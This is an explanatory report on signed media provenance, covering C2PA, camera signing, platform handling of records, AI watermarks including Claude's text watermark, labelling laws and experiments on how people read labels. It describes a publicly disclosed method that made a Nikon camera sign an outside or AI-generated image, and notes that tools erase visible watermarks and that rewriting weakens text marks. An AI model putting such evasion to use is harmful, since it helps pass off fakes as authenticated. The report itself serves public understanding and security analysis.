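Signed media are too new to have much of a track record, so people often try to predict how the public will treat them by comparing them with an older technology, usually the printing press. Some prefer to compare them with the more recent HTTPS, the system that lets a web browser check which site it has reached.

### Arguments from print

Jeff Jarvis, the journalist who wrote *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, compared early print with the internet in an interview that the World Economic Forum (2024) published. He said that people at first did not trust print because "the provenance was not clear". Anybody could print a pamphlet, just as anybody can now post online, so people relied more on those they knew. He cautioned that he was not saying history repeats itself. Freethink's *How does studying 500 years of the printing press help us* reprints the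 interview.

The part about personal relations fits the Royal Society and the booksellers who dealt with Neuchâtel. But the claim that people did not trust print is too sweeping, since people eagerly bought the false Casaubon.

Claussen and Zenobi, two Cambridge scholars, make a more careful version of the argument in their introduction to a collection of essays on early modern fiction and disinformation. For a long time, trusting news had meant trusting the messenger who brought it. With printed news, people had to trust a publication instead, often an anonymous one. Far more people were in this position as literacy in western Europe rose from an estimated 5–15% in 1500 to 50–75% in 1750. On this account, print weakened the personal ties that Jarvis says people fell back on. Both could be true, because a reader with an anonymous pamphlet had nobody to question about it except friends.

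In *Searching for Authenticity*, Zoë Jackson, a historian who studied perjury in seventeenth-century England, writes that people then feared that writing and print could be forged, and did not always assume that a document was better evidence than somebody's memory. By the early eighteenth century the judge Jeffrey Gilbert was arguing that documents were better evidence, because even an honest witness forgets, while the formalities of the law protect a written contract from corruption. Jackson thinks people now have to find a place for AI output in their own ranking of sources, though she notes that, unlike earlier sources, a chatbot's writing has no person behind it.

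Gilbert's argument suggests that people came to trust documents partly because of the legal procedures around them. A signed provenance record could similarly help people trust a picture by naming a company that is accountable for it.

### Objections to the comparison

Some writers reject comparisons between AI and print. The New Savanna blog post *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023) attacks Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, for comparing AI to the press. Wisdom in the Machine Age's *Why AI Is Not the New Printing Press* calls the comparison a false equivalence when people use it to defend chatbots in the classroom. Both posts are about whether AI will change how people think, so their objections apply much less to a narrow comparison between printed imprints and digital provenance labels.

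Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), an essay from a research project on the philosophy of knowledge, offers a different history. In the 1870s the photographer Eugène Appert staged atrocities of the Paris Commune with actors, pasted in the heads of real people, and apparently convinced much of the French public. American newspapers altered photographs so routinely that in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". Following the historian Andie Tucher, the essay argues that photographers responded by debating what was acceptable and creating the profession of photojournalism, with rules against faking. It therefore puts more hope in social norms than in software.

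This is a serious alternative to the history of imprints, because people learned to rely on news photographs without machine-checkable marks. But the essay dates from January 2023, and its argument depends on deepfakes being crude at the time. Convincing fakes are now easy to make, and most people who make them have no professional reputation to lose. The history publication Epoch Magazine argues that AI fakes are more dangerous than traditional forgeries.

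### The comparison with HTTPS

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, calls deepfakes a "solvable problem" and compares signed media to online banking (Smith, 2025, *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’*). In the 1990s many people doubted that anyone would trust the internet with money. HTTPS helped to change that, and people now distrust a bank's site without it. Bores wants them to be equally sceptical of a picture without a signed record, once most legitimate media have one. He concedes that creators have to attach the record and that doing so must become the default.

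The flyingpenguin security blog post *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes* argues that the comparison between signed media and HTTPS works against the person who made it. Browsers enforce HTTPS automatically, so a social media site would have to refuse unsigned pictures to get the same effect. That would favour institutions and put everyone else under suspicion. The payment card industry also forced websites to protect their connections, and nobody has similar power over people who take photographs.

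A reader's comment below the post points out that a website can replace its certificate often, because the certificate only has to work while somebody is visiting, whereas a photograph's signature may have to last for decades. By then, faster computers might make it possible to forge "historical" pictures with old keys.

Even with that pressure, HTTPS spread slowly. SVConline, a trade magazine, quotes Google's figure that only 14% of the million most popular sites supported it in 2013. In 2018, when Google announced that Chrome would label other sites "not secure", 68% of Chrome traffic on Android and Windows used HTTPS, according to the security company Sophos. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that the share of page visits had reached 95–99% by 2020. In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS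 by default* that Chrome would ask every user's permission before opening a public site without HTTPS, starting a year later. The 2013 figure counts sites and the later ones count visits, but the order of events is clear. Google waited until nearly all visits used HTTPS before deciding to interrupt users when it was missing.

### Where books and signed files differ

Predictions from print have to allow for several differences between printers' marks and digital signatures. For example, a craftsman could copy Aldus's dolphin onto any book, but a signature that is valid for one picture won't be valid for a different one.

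Signed media is also much easier to check than an early printed book. A buyer of *Self-stryt* in 1620 needed a genuine copy to compare with the counterfeit, while software can check a signature instantly and for free. But the check helps only if the signed record is still there, and according to C2PA's own security notes, the system doesn't protect against its complete removal.

The early book trade was spread among hundreds of printers and sellers, and no one firm could change how all of them marked their books. A few platforms now carry most copies of popular pictures and videos, so one company's decision to keep or discard provenance records would affect an enormous number of files. Goedecke estimates in *C2PA only works if everything is signed* that a record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a picture, which gives a company that stores billions of pictures a financial reason to discard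 the records.

Fakes also travel faster now than they did in early print. The historian Ada Palmer, quoted in Belshaw's *As long as we have means of communication, there will be disinformation*, describes how the pamphlet trade of the 1510s carried new ideas to thousands of people in the time it had earlier taken to reach dozens. But pamphlets moved no faster than a horse, so Meric Casaubon could spend a few days writing his reply and still reach many of the same readers within weeks. A fake video can reach millions of people in hours, so a correction that takes a week may come after most of them have stopped paying attention.

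Finally, an old book carries physical traces of its printer, like those that identified Israel de Paull, but an exact copy of a digital file carries no traces of the machine that copied it.

### Prediction 1: a missing mark means little until most honest work has one

About one in four British books printed before 1800 had no printer's name, and perhaps one Dutch book in a hundred had a privilege. A buyer who distrusted every book without these marks would have rejected many honest ones. Distrusting every picture without a signed record would probably lead to the same mistake, and a short calculation shows how long that will remain the case.

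Suppose a website receives 1,000 pictures, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and none of the fakes is signed. If 5% of the genuine pictures are signed, the unsigned pictures include 855 genuine ones and all 100 fakes. An unsigned picture then has a 10.5% chance of being fake, barely more than the 10% for all the pictures. If 95% of the genuine pictures are signed, only 45 genuine pictures are unsigned, and an unsigned picture has a 69% chance of being fake.

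If *h* is the share of genuine pictures that have a valid record, a missing record multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − *h*).

| Genuine pictures with a valid record (*h*) | A missing record multiplies the odds of a fake by | Chance that an unsigned picture is fake, if 10% of all pictures are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 1.002 | 10.0% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 10.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 68% | 3.1 | 26% |
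| 90% | 10 | 53% |
| 95% | 20 | 69% |
| 99% | 100 | 92% |

The top row uses IPTC's count of images with a record. The true value for photographs is lower, because OpenAI had signed six of the 15 images IPTC found. Goedecke gives an even smaller share for FotoForensics, an image-analysis website. Only about 600 of the 900,000 pictures it processes each year have a record, and AI tools made nearly all of those.

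A picture counts towards *h* only if its record survives until somebody looks at it. If cameras signed 95% of genuine pictures but websites discarded half the records, *h* would be 47.5%, and a missing record would multiply the odds by 1.9 instead of 20. This is why Goedecke thinks the system needs both cameras that sign by default and social media companies that keep the records.

If a share *s* of the fakes had valid records, the multiplier would be (1 − *s*)/(1 − *h*). The history of HTTPS suggests that many fakes could get them. The technology site 9to5Google quotes Google's Chrome team as saying that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, now use HTTPS. If 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine pictures had a valid record, a missing record would be no evidence either way.

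The arithmetic always holds for a collection as a whole, but the prediction can fail within a smaller group that signs early. If one news agency signed every picture it published, an unsigned picture under its name would be suspicious at once, even if few others signed theirs.

People may also start to distrust unsigned media long before enough genuine media is signed to justify it. Kaye and Dixon warn in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report, that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust. In the 5% example, someone who rejected every unsigned picture would reject 855 genuine ones to avoid 100 fakes.

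### Prediction 2: attackers turn from the mark to the issuer

When a forger cannot copy a signature onto a new picture, the best remaining way to get one is through somebody who can sign. The historical support for predicting that forgers will do this is thin. Printers who wanted the authority of somebody else's mark usually copied it, because copying was cheap. Only a few exploited a real grant, like the Amsterdam firm that sold Montfleury's comedy as Molière's under the theatre's genuine privilege. The prediction therefore depends mostly on signatures being harder to copy than woodcuts.

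Besides stealing a key or finding a signer willing to lie, a forger might get his own certificate under a misleading name. Paquin (2025), a member of C2PA's technical working group, compares this in *Where are you from?* to registering a web address that looks almost the same as a famous one. The signature is valid, but a hurried viewer may mistake the name for the one he expects.

The certificate authorities are an obvious target. C2PA's trust list contained only 26 certificates when Goedecke checked it in mid-2026. A short list is easier to supervise, but one careless authority could cast doubt on every product it certifies. Young and colleagues want checking sites to update their lists after every incident. An issuer can also fail without being attacked, as Venice did when it lost track of the privileges it had issued.

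The attacks should increase as more honest people sign, because a signature will then do more to make a fake look genuine. Today a forger gains little from a signature, since most genuine pictures have none. Suppose instead that 95% of the 900 genuine pictures are signed and that ten of the 100 forgers obtain a signature. Two thirds of the unsigned pictures are then fake, but only about one in 87 of the signed ones.

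This prediction would fail if viewers rarely used checking software, because a forger could then paste the Content Credentials symbol onto a picture and fool nearly as many people without involving a certificate issuer. It would also fail if issuers examined applicants closely and cancelled bad certificates quickly enough that attacking them wasn't worth the effort.

### Prediction 3: people take a mark of origin for a mark of truth

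Dutch readers apparently took privileges as approval, although officials repeatedly denied it. Web users likewise took the padlock that browsers showed beside an HTTPS address as approval of the site. The padlock meant only that the connection was secure, so a thief's website could have one. In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), a survey of 1,880 people, 89% had misconceptions about the padlock. Google replaced it in Chrome with a neutral icon in 2023.

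C2PA's own guide warns against this mistake, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that some promotional material and public statements overstated what the system can do. Viewers may therefore get the wrong idea from its supporters.

Trusting a signed picture is sometimes reasonable, because a newspaper that signs one risks its reputation if the picture misleads people. The mistake is to give every signer the same trust. The simplest test would be to show viewers a signed photograph of a real flood with the wrong town in its caption. If they believed the caption no more than they believed it on an unsigned photograph, the prediction would be wrong. An experiment by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, found that labels made images seem more credible, which is at least consistent with the prediction.

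A label that named the signer and explained what the signature covered might prevent the error, but the evidence is not encouraging. In the padlock survey, people who paid attention to the icon felt reassured by more detailed information about the connection, and a thief's website could show that information too.

### Prediction 4: compulsory naming produces false names and endangers dissidents

A law that makes printers name themselves helps the authorities find those who obey it, but those with the most to fear have the strongest reason to lie. Dutch pirates signed their reprints when copying was legal, and left out their names or invented false ones when it was illegal. Protestant printers who had moved from Lyon to Geneva kept Lyon on their title pages so that Italy and Spain would admit the books, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. False names were also common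 when no law required a name. Most of the "A. Moore" pamphlets came out after England's naming law lapsed in 1695, so legal duty was only one cause among several.

If a government required a personal signature on every picture, people in danger could not easily invent a signer. They could still borrow a phone or pay somebody else to sign, but the record would then name the wrong person and could endanger the lender as well. Apple (2026) warns that C2PA-style records can already put photographers at risk by tying a picture to a device or a person. Paquin has the same worry about newsrooms that need to protect their journalists and sources.

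Goedecke is less concerned. He argues that whistleblowers can delete the record, and that signed pictures would help them answer claims that their evidence is AI-generated. But a whistleblower who deletes the record also loses the proof. Deleting it would not help if websites refused unsigned pictures, as a strict version of Bores's proposal would require.

Better technology could prove this prediction wrong. Apple's Reference Image, a camera mode announced in September 2026, gives every finished picture the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, praises the mode for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity. Gregory works for WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has long promoted trustworthy cameras. Paquin hopes for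 a similar result from zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A government that made this kind of signing compulsory could learn that a camera took a picture without learning whose camera it was.

Testing this prediction would take a country or large platform that ties signatures to people and punishes those who leave them off. The European Union's AI Act is not a good test, because it requires companies to mark AI-generated content but does not make photographers name themselves.

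### Prediction 5: people leave the judging to intermediaries they trust

Few early modern readers could examine a book's type or check a Formosan grammar, so they relied on booksellers, learned friends or a bishop. Software can check a signature for everyone, but somebody still has to decide which certificates the software accepts and what the viewer sees. Most people will never open the record and will see only a label that a phone maker or social media company has chosen, much as they now let the browser decide whether a website's certificate is valid.

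Apple's system takes this furthest. The single signature on every Reference Image protects the photographer's anonymity, but viewers have to trust Apple and cannot judge the photographer. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's own cloud servers.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) recommends using provenance first where authenticity matters most, such as news, elections and courts, and accepts that the rest of the internet will stay noisy. If it does, people will need intermediaries even more for unsigned material, because no software can settle whether it is genuine. A newspaper that phones a photographer to check a picture would be doing roughly what Hans Sloane did when he wrote to a Jesuit about Psalmanazar.

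The intermediaries people trust may be bad judges, as the Bishop of London was of Psalmanazar. Readers might also reject every intermediary and accept whatever suits their own side, as Meric Casaubon thought buyers of the book falsely published under his father's name had done. The prediction that people will rely on intermediaries would be weakened if many readers did this, or if the public routinely opened provenance records and reached its own conclusions. For the public to do that, provenance checkers would first have to stop giving opposite answers about the same picture.

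## Signed provenance in use, 2025 to 2026

By late 2026 several makers sold cameras that sign pictures, and anyone could check a file for some AI watermarks for free. Laws in the European Union, California and China required AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The predictions can therefore be compared with what happened, although there is much more evidence about how the systems work than about how many people rely on them.

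### Cameras, phones and newsrooms

C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Membership is a poor measure of use, because a company can join without signing anything or preserving the provenance records on other people's content.

Camera makers have concentrated on professionals. In May 2026 Canon announced a signing system for news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon 2026). It works with the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, issues certificates, adds time-stamps and checks a picture's history. Sony has teamed up with the Associated Press, Canon with Reuters and Nikon with Agence France-Presse. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* warns that these partnerships could produce separate systems instead of a common standard.

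Signed photographs already reach broadcasters in growing numbers, but video is further behind. In 2025 Sony released the first camcorder that could sign its recordings, 小寺 (2026) writes in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), a report on a broadcasters' meeting in Tokyo that October. Broadcasters want the provenance record to survive from the lens to the viewer's screen. Adobe Premiere supports this, but the specialised programs that newsrooms use for editing do not, and storage systems and encoders need changes too. A signed video can therefore lose its record inside the organisation that filmed it, before it reaches social media.

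People first expected C2PA to help them spot fakes. 小寺 argues that its purpose has reversed because AI video now looks real, and that the pressing job is signing genuine footage. His example is Ukraine's public broadcaster, which has faced AI-made disinformation during the war. A broadcaster that signed everything it published would benefit even while few others signed.

The British government is trying something similar. On 6 October 2026 it announced a trial of C2PA records on some official material, to help people recognise genuine government communications.

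Apple's Reference Image instead uses a single shared signature. Far more people carry an iPhone than a professional Canon, so Apple's choice could affect more pictures than any camera maker's.

### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera, the first Nikon product to write C2PA records (Nikon, 2025). Photographers applied for a certificate through the company's online service, Nikon Imaging Cloud, and loaded it into the camera. Nikon said they could then prove that a photograph came from a Nikon camera.

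Adam Horshack, a photographer with two Z6IIIs, found a way around this within days. He made a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and photographed it with the camera that had no certificate. Then he moved the memory card to the certified camera and used its multiple-exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. He chose the photograph of the graphic as the first exposure and took the second with the lens cap on. The certified camera signed the merged picture, although it had added only a black frame. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that the picture passed an online check.

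Horshack got the camera to sign an outside picture without breaking the cryptography. Nikon had let the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode accept such a picture through an ordinary menu, and the camera signed the result. Microsoft's researchers later warned that makers must protect the whole path from sensor to signature.

This first picture was a photograph taken by a Nikon, though only of a graphic. Later in September, Horshack wrote a program that converts an ordinary image file into Nikon's raw format and used it to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* prints his account. The pug came out in two tones, which he said was only because he had not had time to write a proper colour conversion.

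Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the release, and suspended the service. This stopped new certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud. Nikon then emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their proof along with Horshack. Time-stamps could not have preserved the photographers' proof, because the flaw had existed since the service opened.

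Even so, the pug picture passed. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that common verification tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack made them check, his pictures failed, as they should have. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source verification tool, to make this check the default.

The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes the open-source code, still leaves the live check off by default, according to its *Settings reference* and *Configuring SDK settings*. The code can also read a certificate's status from the file itself, if the signer stored it there. But signing software does not fetch that status by default, and a status saved on the day of signing cannot show a later revocation. Anyone who builds a checking site can turn the live check on, so two sites may give different answers about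 the pug.

Nikon's service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). Nikon updated the Z6III's software again in October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists fixes for exposure and autofocus but none for signing.

The case partly supports the prediction that forgers will obtain genuine signatures instead of copying them. Horshack showed that this could be done, but he published his method and was not trying to deceive anyone. He needed only a camera feature that its makers had not treated as part of the signing system, without a stolen key, dishonest signer or careless certificate authority.

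### What survives an upload

Pictures that leave a camera or an AI service with a valid provenance record usually go to a social media site next. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its record listed OpenAI and marked the video as AI-generated. They then posted it on eight major platforms with the default settings. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the record. Only YouTube notified viewers, in a description they had to click to see, which called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

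The test used only one clip, but every platform failed in the same way. Three of the companies responsible, Google (YouTube), Meta (Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft (LinkedIn), sat on C2PA's steering committee. If these platforms treat camera records the same way, a signed photograph posted there would look the same as an unsigned one.

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that autumn. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label what their own tools had produced.

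This test measured something different from the Post's. A platform can read a file's record on upload, use it to add a label, and then discard the record, so viewers see the label but cannot inspect the evidence behind it. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data for internal purposes without showing it to anyone.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with IPTC's explanation for them.

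| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | What it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | C2PA records from OpenAI and Google, but nothing from Meta |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's C2PA records and Meta's simpler tag, but not Google's C2PA records |
| YouTube | About 50% | Everything from OpenAI, but not some of Meta's images |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed some of Meta's images |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | Some of Meta's images, apparently through the simpler tag |

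LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised the output of two of the three companies, which fits their identical scores. Meta's AI service writes an ordinary IPTC tag, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA records but follow different versions of the standard. IPTC recommends that AI companies include both kinds of mark. That would be easy for the companies, but it would not help on platforms that ignore both.

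With labelling this unreliable, a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose that 10% of the pictures on a site are AI-generated, that all of them come from the tools Indicator tested, and that the site never labels a genuine picture by mistake. An unlabelled picture would then have a 3.5% chance of being AI-generated at LinkedIn's labelling rate and an 8.7% chance at Instagram's, which is close to the 10% chance for any picture on the site. Both figures are optimistic, because someone who wants to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark.

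In July 2026 TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee. The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026) reports that the company had by then labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, counting labels from Content Credentials, watermarks and the people who posted them. Without the number of AI videos uploaded, this total cannot show whether TikTok was labelling a larger share than the third it managed in March. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already on the committee when the Post tested their platforms, so joining is not good evidence that TikTok will keep records.

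### Watermarks and public checkers

People also remove marks on purpose. OpenAI put a visible "Sora" logo on its videos, and NewsGuard's *OpenAI's Sora* describes a test in which a free online tool erased it in about four minutes. Other services that remove the logo appeared soon after the app did. Viewers can now infer from a visible logo that a video is probably AI-made, but can conclude very little when there isn't one.

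Hidden watermarks are harder to remove. The most widely used is Google's SynthID, which OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao have also adopted. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had put SynthID on more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026. Google's researchers reported in 2025 that a version made for partners was still detected in 99.72% of marked images after the worst changes they tried, and was wrongly detected in 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37% of marked images. But Google ran this test itself, and it has published no accuracy figures for its public checker. It warns users that heavy editing and compression can weaken the mark.

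Between October 2025 and October 2026, Google and OpenAI both opened their detectors to the public. In May, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced a free tool that checks images for a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. At launch it could recognise only images from OpenAI. In July the company added audio and a way for other organisations to build the check into their own software. On 6 October 2026 Google opened its detector to anyone with an account. It accepts images, video and audio, and covers the four companies that use SynthID.

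Neither company treats a negative result as proof that a person made the file, because the file may come from a system that adds no mark, or somebody may have damaged the mark. A positive result is much stronger evidence, but people check so many files that even a low error rate produces many false positives. Google says it receives a million requests a day across its products. If 900,000 of these involved unmarked files and the 0.1% error rate applied, about 900 files a day would wrongly appear to be AI-made.

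Google limits how many files a person can check each day and bans automated checking. These limits may slow attackers who want to study the detector, but they also prevent a newsroom from running its whole archive through the site. OpenAI, by contrast, has opened its check to other software.

### Disclosure left to the maker

Where marks are missing, platforms depend on people to admit that they used AI. The Star (2025) reported in December that creators did not always do so. One unlabelled TikTok video showed the White House with what sounded like Donald Trump berating his Cabinet, and more than 3 million people watched it within days. Fox News had published an article that treated another fake as genuine public anger about food stamp abuse, and later took the article down.

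Political campaigns faced the same choice in the US midterm elections of November 2026. That October, Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% did not disclose it. The true share may be higher, because videos that disclose their use of AI are easier for researchers to find.

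Some of the 220 used AI harmlessly, for example to replace stock footage of a farm or a street. Others made an opponent appear to say things they had not said. Addicting Info's *How to label AI-generated content* notes that several states have laws on election deepfakes, so disclosure was not purely voluntary. The count does not show how many of the unlabeled videos broke one of these laws. It suggests that campaigns seldom volunteer a label that might make an advertisement less persuasive, much as printers of risky pamphlets seldom gave their names.

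### The laws now in force

Three sets of rules on labelling AI media had taken effect by December 2026.

| Law | Start date | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | 1 September 2025 | AI services and the platforms that distribute their output | Add visible labels and a hidden label in the file's data; platforms must check for them |
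| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | 2 August 2026 | Companies that provide generative AI, and some that publish its output | Mark output so that software can detect it; tell people about deepfakes |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | AI companies with more than a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, video and audio; offer a free checking tool |

A California law signed in October 2025 extended the Act to large platforms from 1 January 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones from 2028. Platforms will have to show users any provenance data a file carries, and must not knowingly strip it. These duties directly address what the Post found, but they had not taken effect when the Post and Indicator ran their tests. India, South Korea and Vietnam have approved or are introducing their own rules.

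The EU supplements Article 50 with a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet their duties. About 190 companies have committed to it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. OpenAI helped draft it and supports it. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that its second audit confirmed nobody could take the platforms' voluntary promises seriously. He had an interest in that conclusion, but the labelling rates support it.

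These laws put the main duty on companies, whereas the English decrees of the seventeenth century made every printer sign. So far the laws have given photographers no new reason to use a false name. China's rules come closest to the older approach. A user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log, including information about that user, for at least six months.

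### Claude's marked text

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would watermark the text its Claude models write. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* presents the watermark, which applies to models launched from 2 August, as part of the company's commitment to the EU code. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic to add text watermarks to future Claude models*, reports that the mark applies worldwide, although the law behind it is European, because Anthropic cannot yet reliably limit it by region. OpenAI extended its own marking to text in October, but only in the EU.

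A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and at many points several choices would do. The watermark tilts these choices in a hidden pattern that a detector can look for later. In a simplified version, a secret rule splits the possible words into two halves at each step, and the watermark makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Suppose ordinary writing uses words from the favored half 50% of the time and marked writing uses them 60% of the time. A marked passage of 100 words would have about 60 favored words. Ordinary writing would have at least that many by chance about 3% of the time. For a passage of 1,000 words with 600 favored ones, that chance falls below one in a billion.

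If somebody rewrote half of those 1,000 words, the count would fall to about 550. About one in 1,000 passages of ordinary writing would also reach that count, so a university that checked 10,000 essays at that threshold would wrongly flag about ten. This is why Anthropic says the detector may miss text that is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing.

In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the technology writer John Gruber (2026) objected that Anthropic's watermark tampers with the writing itself. Anthropic had first claimed that the mark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response. Gruber had taken this to mean invisible characters hidden between the words, and was angry to learn that the mark affected the choice of words. He considers it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity to record where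 a text came from.

The objection is strongest if the watermark sometimes favors a worse word. A model's choices are partly random anyway, and picking differently between two equally good words does no harm. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. A blind comparison of marked and unmarked answers could settle the point, but it would not satisfy users who object that they cannot turn the mark off.

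Other critics accept marking but think Anthropic marks too much. As Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, the EU law exempts text that a model has only proofread, but Claude marks that too. Anthropic has acknowledged this, warning that text may carry a detectable mark even if Claude only corrected, formatted or translated a person's work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). A publisher, however, can print an article written entirely by AI without a label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

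A detected mark therefore shows that Claude handled a text, but not who wrote it. A teacher who treated it as proof of cheating would make much the same mistake as the Dutch readers who took a privilege for official approval. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Techdirt, 2026), Mike Masnick argues that the burden will fall on people with good reasons to use AI, such as disabled people and those writing in a second language. He also thinks the EU legislated against a threat that never really materialised. He is more persuasive about text than about video, where unlabelled fakes have reached millions of viewers.

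### Risks to sources

WITNESS, the human rights organisation, warned of a different danger in a 2026 report on privacy. It supports transparency rules in general and took part in the work on the EU code. Masnick quotes its example of a documentary filmmaker whose editing software supports C2PA because her distributors require it. The program asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, it adds these details to the record of every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is buried in an advanced menu. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and when she tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file's record includes her name.

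The filmmaker is invented, but the report's argument does not depend on her being real. C2PA does not require a name, but a programmer can make adding one the default, and few users read settings menus. A regulator who required C2PA records in order to expose AI fakes could cause this by accident, without any government misusing the system.

WITNESS also expects some governments to misuse provenance records deliberately. A state could require journalists to register with a national authority before their pictures could carry a valid record. The standard already allows records to include identity, so it would not need to change. This is close to the prediction that compulsory naming endangers dissidents, although WITNESS describes it as a risk and does not report a case. None of the three labelling laws in force requires photographers to register in this way.

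A record can also identify someone even if it doesn't contain their name. WITNESS imagines officials collecting an activist's published photographs over several months and using their times, places and device numbers to reconstruct the activist's movements, even though no single picture would reveal much.

Apple's shared signature and zero-knowledge proofs would both reduce these risks, but neither could hide an openly recorded place or time. Broadcasters at the Tokyo meeting heard a simpler recommendation, to sign with the organisation's identity. A newspaper could do the same for a freelancer, taking responsibility for the picture without naming the photographer. This would protect people with a newsroom's support, but not somebody filming alone with a cheap phone.

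Checking a file can compromise the viewer's privacy as well. Google requires users to sign in before they upload a file. It deletes the file after giving a result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The live revocation check that would have caught the Nikon pug image poses a similar privacy risk, so C2PA leaves it optional.

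## Experiments on how people read provenance labels

Researchers have tested how people interpret provenance labels and AI labels, mostly in online surveys where paid participants judge mock news pages or social media posts.

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed an imitation Twitter feed to 595 people in the United States and Britain. Each person rated nine images and videos on five-point scales for how much they trusted each item and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They did this first without provenance information, then again with a small icon on each item that opened a panel listing where it came from and how it had been edited.

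When the panel showed that a picture combined several others, belief in the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. About half the participants saw a feed in which some provenance records were marked "incomplete", meaning that somebody had edited the picture in a program that does not support C2PA, or "invalid", meaning that somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain either word, because platforms seldom explain new labels.

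| Record shown | Change in belief in true claims | Change in belief in false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

An invalid record reduced trust in true claims more than in false ones. The lower two rows rest on very few pictures, so differences between the pictures may explain some of the gap. Comparing the same picture in both feeds is fairer. Trust in one honest news photograph fell 0.48 points more when its record was marked incomplete than when it looked normal, and trust in another fell 1.13 points more when its record was marked invalid.

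An incomplete record made honest news less believable than no record at all, though the cause is usually innocent, such as a photo editor using older software. This supports the advice of Microsoft's researchers to show the public only high-confidence results. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who had reason to hope for a better result, co-wrote the study.

### Do people notice the label?

Feng's participants saw a picture explaining the icon before they used it, and a few said they would otherwise have missed the icon. The experiment therefore shows what people do with a label after someone points it out.

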